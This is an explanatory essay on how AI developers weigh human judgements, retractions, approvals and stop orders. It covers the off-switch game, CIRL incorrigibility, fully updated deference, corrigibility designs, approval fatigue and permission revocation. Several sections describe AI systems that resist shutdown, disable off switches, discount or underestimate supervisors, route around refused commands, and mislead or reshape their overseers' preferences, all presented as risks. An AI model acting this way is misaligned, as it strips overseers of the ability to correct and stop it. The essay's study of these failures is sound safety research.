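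Where the right to erasure applies, the developer has to delete the stored verdict. It may also have to change a model trained on that verdict, but this is unsettled and depends largely on whether the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, so people can't demand erasure from the model. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, decided that whether a model contains personal data depends on the case. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant.

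By that test, an ordinary assistant probably doesn't have to change when one judge withdraws, because a single choice between two answers would be very hard to recover from its parameters. A system like jury learning is different because it is meant to predict how named or coded individuals would vote. The developer should expect to delete at least the part that represents the judge who withdrew. The developer should also expect to delete that judge's confusion matrix.

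Unlawful training is a separate problem. The Board said authorities could order a developer to erase a dataset or even the model. In the United States, a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission already required the photo app Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

### How people respond to retracted information

Software can remove a withdrawn vote exactly, but the vote may still influence people who have seen it. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. Participants relied on the paint and gas less when the correction came with another explanation, such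 as arson.

People may have doubted the correction, or found the story hard to follow without the closet. Duarte Gonçalves, Jonathan Libgober and Jack Willis removed most of that ambiguity in *Retractions: Updating from Complex Information*. Their participants estimated the colour of a hidden ball from a series of draws, some of which were pure noise. Sometimes participants learned that an earlier draw had been noise, which should have returned their estimate to what it would have been without that draw. Their estimates moved only part of the way back, and they responded less to a retraction than to new evidence of equal strength. They were also slower and less accurate after retractions, which suggests that undoing an inference is harder than making one.

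Corrected misinformation often has only a small remaining effect on people's beliefs. A 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found an average correlation of about 0.05 between the two. But corrections worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when the correction came late. All three are likely when an expert's verdict has circulated among reviewers for months.

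A developer shouldn't rely on asking a second reviewer to ignore a retracted verdict. If the question matters, the developer should ask someone who never saw the verdict. If that isn't possible, it should explain in the retraction notice what was wrong and give the correct answer if there is one.

### Pressure and manipulation

When judgements are easy to revoke, people can also get rid of inconvenient ones. Suppose ten testers examine an AI system and four find a serious fault. If the company persuades three of those four to withdraw their judgements, the record shows one fault in seven tests instead of four in ten. Testers who depend on the company for work may find it hard to refuse.

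Pressure also makes a retraction weaker evidence that the verdict was wrong. Suppose, as before, that the most reliable of the four judges would freely retract 30% of her wrong verdicts and 2% of her right ones. Suppose someone then pressures her into retracting 20% of the verdicts she would otherwise have kept, whether or not they are right. She now retracts 44% of her wrong verdicts and 21.6% of her right ones, so a retracted verdict for A has a likelihood ratio of 9 × 0.216 / 0.44 = 4.4. The probability that A is better is 57%, compared with 15% if all her retractions were voluntary. A developer who automatically deletes retracted verdicts would therefore lose evidence for A when the judge has been pressured.

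Outsiders can also abuse revocation. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* considers deletion requests that an adversary makes to damage a model. Checking who sent a request prevents the crudest attacks. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) splits each change of belief into a proposal, a verification and a commitment, and checks the sender's identity, the time and the signature. None of these checks would detect that a real judge was acting under pressure.

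Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tested a rule for accepting users' corrections. The system accepts any correction to a stored belief if its confidence in that belief is below 0.75. Above that level, it accepts a correction only if a separate document store supports it. When corrections contradicted a stored belief, the system accepted 12 of 27 true ones (44%) and 19 of 131 false ones (15%).

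The rule therefore accepted a larger share of the true corrections than of the false ones, but 19 of the 31 it accepted were false, because the test contained far more false corrections. It also rejected more than half of the true corrections. Cochinescu acknowledges that an adversary could rewrite any weakly held belief without supporting evidence. The experiment used a very small model and 60 facts, so the percentages won't carry over to other systems. As designed, all 42 acknowledged revisions could be traced to an entry in the audit log, but an entry doesn't show that the new value is true.

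Only some revocations should be difficult. A judge who withdraws consent shouldn't have to give a reason or convince anyone, and where Article 7(3) applies, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. When a judge retracts a judgement, the developer can reasonably ask what was wrong with it and have another judge check the item. Disqualifying a judge should require the most evidence, because it removes many judgements at once and the developer may benefit from silencing a critic. Someone outside the team whose system the judge criticised should make that decision, and the judge should be able to contest it.

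The developer can also publish the number of withdrawn judgements for each kind of revocation, without keeping the judgements' contents. In the case of the ten testers, a reader would see one fault in seven tests and three withdrawals. With so few people, even those numbers might help someone identify who withdrew, so an independent auditor may have to hold them instead.

A withdrawn objection shouldn't automatically count as an approval. Suppose A in the four-judge example means "this system is unsafe", and the developer will release the system if the probability of A is below 25%. Withdrawing one tester's verdict would lower the probability from 73% to 23% and permit the release, even though nobody had learned anything new about the system. Before releasing it, the developer should ask another tester of the same quality who has not seen the withdrawn verdict. That tester's finding would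 either return the probability to 73% or lower it to 3%.

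## Approvals and stop orders as evidence and as commands

A tester who calls a system unsafe gives the developer evidence, and the developer decides what to do about it. A supervisor who tells a running agent to stop gives a command, which also implies a judgement that something is going wrong. Approvals likewise combine a judgement with permission to act.

The judgement behind an approval or stop order can be true or false, unlike the command itself. The judgement therefore has a likelihood ratio, and a developer can discount it if the supervisor was tired or misread the screen. The command counts, like a vote, because of who gave it, so the developer need only check whether that person had the authority to give it and whether it is still in force.

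Suppose a supervisor mistakes a folder of temporary files for an archive and orders the agent deleting them to stop. The agent should stop. The developer can then find the mistake, let the agent continue, and keep the episode out of the training data so that the system doesn't learn to leave temporary files alone. Stopping delays the work by a few minutes, but an agent free to discount her order might also keep deleting when the folder really is an archive.

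An approval permits an action without requiring it, so it leaves the system more room to act on its own estimates than a stop order does. If a reviewer approves a payment and the agent then finds that the account number is wrong, the agent should ask again, even though it still has permission. Permission is also valid when the reviewer clicks through without reading, so an agent that proceeds has not disobeyed anyone. But the developer has almost no new evidence that the action is safe and should arrange a better review. Doubts about people's judgement can therefore justify holding back from an approved action, but not going ahead after a stop order.

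### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a system that aims to maximise value for a person would let that person switch it off. The system can act at once, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the system off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The person knows what the action is worth, but the system can only assign probabilities to its possible values.

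Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs with probability p | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p | 6 − 10p |

Waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, while acting at once is worth 2. At an error rate of 40% the two options are equal, and above that the system does better by its own calculation if it doesn't give the person a chance to object.

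Bayes' theorem gives the same threshold. The odds that the action is good start at 1.5 to 1. An objection from someone who errs 40% of the time divides those odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which makes them even. If the person errs more often, the action is still more likely good than bad after the objection.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the system waits only for people whose error rate is lower than its own estimated chance of being wrong. A system that gives its action a 99% chance of being right would ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. When the possible loss is larger, the system waits for people who err more often. If it estimates a 95% chance that an action is worth +10, it waits for people who err up to 5% of the time when the bad outcome is worth −10, and up to about 34% of the time when the bad outcome is worth −100. This helps only if the system has estimated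 the loss correctly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system always has some incentive to wait for a person who never errs, provided that it considers both good and bad outcomes possible. For a fallible person, they assume that the system's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of a correction

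Responsiveness is how much more likely the person becomes, on average, to allow an action as its value rises. A correction is a decision that overrides the system's best guess. The second term is what the system would expect to lose if corrections had nothing to do with the action's value, as when lightning disables a machine. The incentive to wait is stronger when the system is more uncertain and the person is more responsive.

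In the Boltzmann model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A model with a constant error rate is therefore probably too pessimistic about serious and obvious dangers. Both models are too optimistic about dangers that people consistently overlook.

A system is sometimes right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. But the same formula applies to adults. Dawid and Skene's model, questions with known answers and track records all produce estimates of p. A developer who gives the system these estimates and the freedom to act on them enables it to calculate which people to ignore. As the system becomes more accurate, or merely more confident, it will also calculate that fewer people are worth waiting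 for.

A developer could make the system less certain than its evidence warrants, which would strengthen its incentive to wait. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this reduced the value the system produced, and the loss was greater when the system had more actions to choose from.

### Wrong models of the person

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue that some disobedience can be beneficial. They compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does what seems best. If the person sometimes errs and the second robot's model is correct, its best strategy never does worse on average than obedience and eventually does better. However, the person gives up control, because as the robot learns, it comes to follow only orders to do what it would have done anyway. If 80% of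 the person's orders are optimal, the robot's obedience falls towards 80%.

The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked some features people cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose a delivery robot's model covers speed and cost but not noise, and its owner orders it to take a longer route at night. No combination of speed and cost explains the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

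Milli and colleagues found one method that was less sensitive to errors about people's reliability. It picks the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, and under the Boltzmann model its choice of action doesn't depend on how noisy it assumes people are. They also suggest that the robot obey for a trial period, such as ten orders, while checking whether it would have followed them based on its model. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

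*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming mistake can remove a system's incentive to obey. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, and the system calculates the risky action as worth 2 or +54. Both values exceed 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

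This loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since the game's maximum gain is 2, its expected value is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty system still calculates a higher expected gain from continuing. If the programmers instead hard-code the shutdown, the person can order the safe action and switch off any system that disobeys. The game's expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

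The hard-coded switch also fails if the system can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey considers giving the system as much reward for shutting down as it would otherwise have expected. In his examples, this works if avoiding the switch leaves the system slightly worse off, and fails if it leaves the system slightly better off. A large fixed reward for shutting down also fails, because even a system without faults would then shut down.

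Carey also found a gap in the trial period that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose a faulty system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It will appear to predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then choose the bad action every time. He therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system should have no incentive to remove this module and a slight incentive to keep it.

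### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person is the only source of information about what the action is worth. Suppose the system can also disable the switch, find out whether the action is good, and act only if it is. In the earlier example, this is worth 6 − c, where c is the value lost in getting the information, while waiting for the person is worth 6 − 10p, where p is the person's error rate. If the person errs 10% of the time, the system has an incentive to disable the switch whenever c is less than 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly observes that deference depends on where else the system can get the same information and on how well calibrated the system is.

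*Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general argument against relying on uncertainty:

1. A system that is unsure what people want, but expects them to know, has a reason to let them correct it.
2. If people's behaviour reveals what they want, the system can also learn it by observing them.
3. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.
4. A capable system can foresee this, so it may resist shutdown now in order to learn first and act later.
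5. If the rule by which it learns is faulty, it will end up with the wrong goal, and people will be unable to correct it.

Making the system believe it can't learn from people would remove the second step, but it would also remove the first, because the system would have no reason to think that people know better.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a system that assumes people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a horrified programmer tries to switch it off. The system then rules out blue paperclips. It could let people take over, since they know which of the other two they want. But it could do better by its own standard if it resisted, asked them their favourite colour, and filled the universe with the item of that colour.

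Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied that the example gives the truth zero probability from the start, which a sensible designer would never do. A system that considered a broader range of possibilities, he argued, would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Even if its final goal were 0.1% off, people might get 99.9% of the value they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

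The article credits the argument to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. Yudkowsky answered that a system stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to end far from human values. In his view, even a perfect rule would produce a system that people couldn't stop, although they would never need to.

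The main question, according to Astral Codex Ten, is whether the system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's argument depends on the prior being broad enough, and Carey's example shows how easily a model can go wrong. Stop orders are needed for the cases where the model is wrong, so it's unwise to make obedience depend on a model that may be faulty.

### Keeping commands outside the calculation

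*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a standard definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Making the system uncertain about its goal is only one way to achieve this. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two others that don't require the system to think the person stopping it is right: making it indifferent to shutdown, and making it plan as if shutdown would never happen.

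*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives obedience its own term in the system's goal. The system maximises a weighted sum of five terms, listed here in order of priority: waiting for people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait.

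In the earlier example, suppose waiting earns an extra 50 points and acting at once loses 50. If we ignore the three terms in between, waiting is worth 56 − 10p, which is at least 46, while acting is worth −48. The system waits however unreliable the person is, so its estimate of p no longer affects whether it obeys.

Nayebi also proves that a system can be corrigible without being beneficial. If the person errs 70% of the time, waiting has an expected value of −1, and the system waits anyway. His guarantee of a benefit holds only if the person switches the system off whenever that is the better choice. When the terms are learned from data, the guarantee also weakens in proportion to the errors in learning them. The design therefore still needs good judges, but it leaves people to deal with their own unreliability, by training the supervisor or adding another, instead of letting the system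 ignore them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) goes further in separating obedience from what the system knows about people. It proposes a way to modify any goal, even one unrelated to human wishes, so that the system accepts changes to it. These proposals respond to a gap identified in *Human Control* (2023), which reported that no algorithm then known gave systems an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

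The toddler example also has a simpler solution. The car's designers can decide in advance that only certain adults may stop it remotely. The car then checks whether an order comes from one of them, without estimating whether the adult is right. This check needs careful design too, because a system could disobey any order by doubting its origin. For most software agents, a sensible rule would be to pause on any plausible stop order and require verified authority to resume. Attackers could exploit this rule to interrupt useful work, but an unnecessary pause is usually easier to recover from than an action that nobody could stop.

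Stopping can itself be dangerous, for instance when a car is in the fast lane or a program has moved half of a database. The designers should define a safe way to stop beforehand, such as pulling over or restoring the old database, and have the stop order trigger it. The danger isn't a good reason to let the system decide whether to obey.

### Approval fatigue

Stop orders are rare, but a coding agent may request hundreds of approvals in a session. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may reflect habit or deadlines, so a developer shouldn't take it as a sign of growing trust in the agent.

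*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving damage to files by AI agents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them (36%). In 80 the agent's actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had switched off all prompts, in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, and some reports involved both. One request was to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often approvals fail.

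Published approval rates are scarce, and readers could learn little from them alone. Suppose 5% of an agent's requests are unacceptable. One reviewer rejects exactly those, and another rejects a random 5% without reading them. Both approve 95% of requests, but the second reviewer's approvals have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they are no evidence that a request is acceptable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also describes planting proposals with a material error to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the organisation's policy states.

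Asking a reviewer to approve every action can make review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who is on the three-hundredth. As an invented example, suppose three of an agent's 300 actions are harmful. A tired reviewer who sees all 300 and catches 30% of the harmful ones stops 0.9 on average. If a filter instead selects five actions, two of them harmful, a fresh reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful ones she sees stops 1.8 on average. This advantage depends on the filter. If it had selected only one harmful action, the fresh reviewer would also have stopped 0.9.

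A good filter is hard to build when people disagree about which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* found an agreement of 0.52 on 125 actions that several reviewers labelled, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some agent software already offers ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. Anthropic added an automatic mode to Claude Code partly for this reason, and GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve one action or a whole session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the agent may do. It identifies screening by risk as the only approach claimed to combine few prompts with high security, but found no commercial product that used it.

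### Scope, expiry and revocation of permissions

A narrow permission limits the damage from a careless approval. If a user approves one deletion without reading the request, the agent can delete only the files in that request. If the user carelessly chooses "always allow", the agent can also make future deletions that nobody has described yet. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a survey's finding that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

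Permission should cover one specific effect, and the approval prompt should show that effect. "Delete these 12 files" is better than a line of code that deletes them. These prompts need not be frequent. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tied approvals to exact effects on 97 harmless test tasks. Agents completed all of them with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, although the approvers were simulated.

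A refusal should apply to the effect of a command as well as the command itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents try alternative paths after a refusal. If a user refuses one command for deleting a folder, the agent may find another that does the same thing. Limits on totals are also necessary, because 50 separately approved payments of €100 add up to €5,000. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend a decision for every action and list limits on accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems.

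An old approval can gradually lose weight as evidence, but as a permission it is either in force or not, so it needs a definite end, which may be a time or an event. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order waits in a queue. The order was authorised under version 41 of the agent's permissions. Before it goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit and version 42. A worker program that checks only whether the order was once approved will still send it. In Shajari's design, the final checkpoint compares the version numbers and rejects the order, and the agent has to apply again. He tested this in one domain, with a simulated broker.

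A person may also need to withdraw permission while the agent is working. Unlike a retraction, this changes only what the agent may do from then on, and it doesn't imply that the permission was a mistake.

Revoking an agent's authorization may not stop its work, because the agent may already have handed tasks to other programs. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has made a reservation with an outside service and queued a message. The user cancels the task and receives a confirmation, the agent's access credential becomes invalid, and its process ends. A remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

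Their remedy is to block the old permission wherever it could still have an effect, then account for every piece of work already handed over. The result is "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell", and a lack of response never counts as "stopped". If a shared worker also has valid permission from someone else, it may continue under that permission. In their tests, cancellation alone let a late effect through, but the full procedure blocked it. The procedure can't undo effects that occurred before the block, such as a sent email, which is a reason to ask for approval before irreversible actions even when they seem routine.

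### Who sets the weights

If the system keeps its own estimates of people's reliability, it can gain freedom to act by lowering them. In the off-switch example, raising a supervisor's estimated error rate from 10% to 45% cuts the value of waiting from 5 to 1.5, below the value of 2 from acting at once. Training that rewards finished tasks could favour a system that underestimates its supervisors, without anyone intending it, because such a system gets interrupted less often.

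The system can contribute data, such as how often reviewers later reversed their approvals, but people should decide how to use that data to weight each reviewer's approvals, and should store the weights where the system can't edit them. Someone outside the product team should approve any reduction in a reviewer's weight, as with disqualifying a judge. The system should treat a stop order as a command, with no weight attached.

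A filter that decides which actions need approval gives human judgement zero weight on every action it lets through without approval. The agent should not be able to influence this filter by how it describes its actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* concludes that an agent's own account of where a request came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

### When the system can influence its judges

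Protecting the weights is not enough if the system can change the judgements. The earlier reviewer catches 80% of unacceptable actions, and her approval has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the agent's explanations lead her to drop half her objections to those actions, she catches only 40%, and the ratio falls to 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. A developer who measured her reliability without those explanations would still use 5. To reduce this influence, the prompts in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* described each action without recommending approval.

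A model's influence on people can also make them look less worth obeying. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the judges' error rate rose from 31.3% before the model's training to 45.7% afterwards. With the payoffs of the off-switch example, the value of waiting for these judges would fall from about 2.9 to 1.4. A system that calculated whether to defer would have stopped deferring because of errors its own training had caused.

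Nayebi's system gives truthfulness priority over the task, which rules out lying to the supervisor. But an agent can mislead without lying by leaving out inconvenient facts, and persuading a supervisor not to use the off switch has the same effect as disabling it. Supervisors should therefore get some of their information from logs and instruments that the agent doesn't control.

A system may also change what people want. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent that updates its values as it learns may have an incentive to steer which values it ends up with, if it can affect what it learns. Suppose an assistant earns a point for each answer a user approves. It averages 0.6 points per answer from users who insist on sources and 0.9 from those who don't, so it gains by making users care less about sources. Armstrong's argument is theoretical and doesn't show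 how often this happens.

The usual reliability checks would miss such a change because the user's later approvals are sincere, consistent, and accurately reflect what the user now prefers. A developer could look for it by having regular users and people who have never used the assistant judge the same answers every few months. If regular users become more lenient while newcomers don't, the assistant may have changed the regular users' standards, or they may have learned something that newcomers don't know. The developer would have to ask the regular users for their reasons to find out which.
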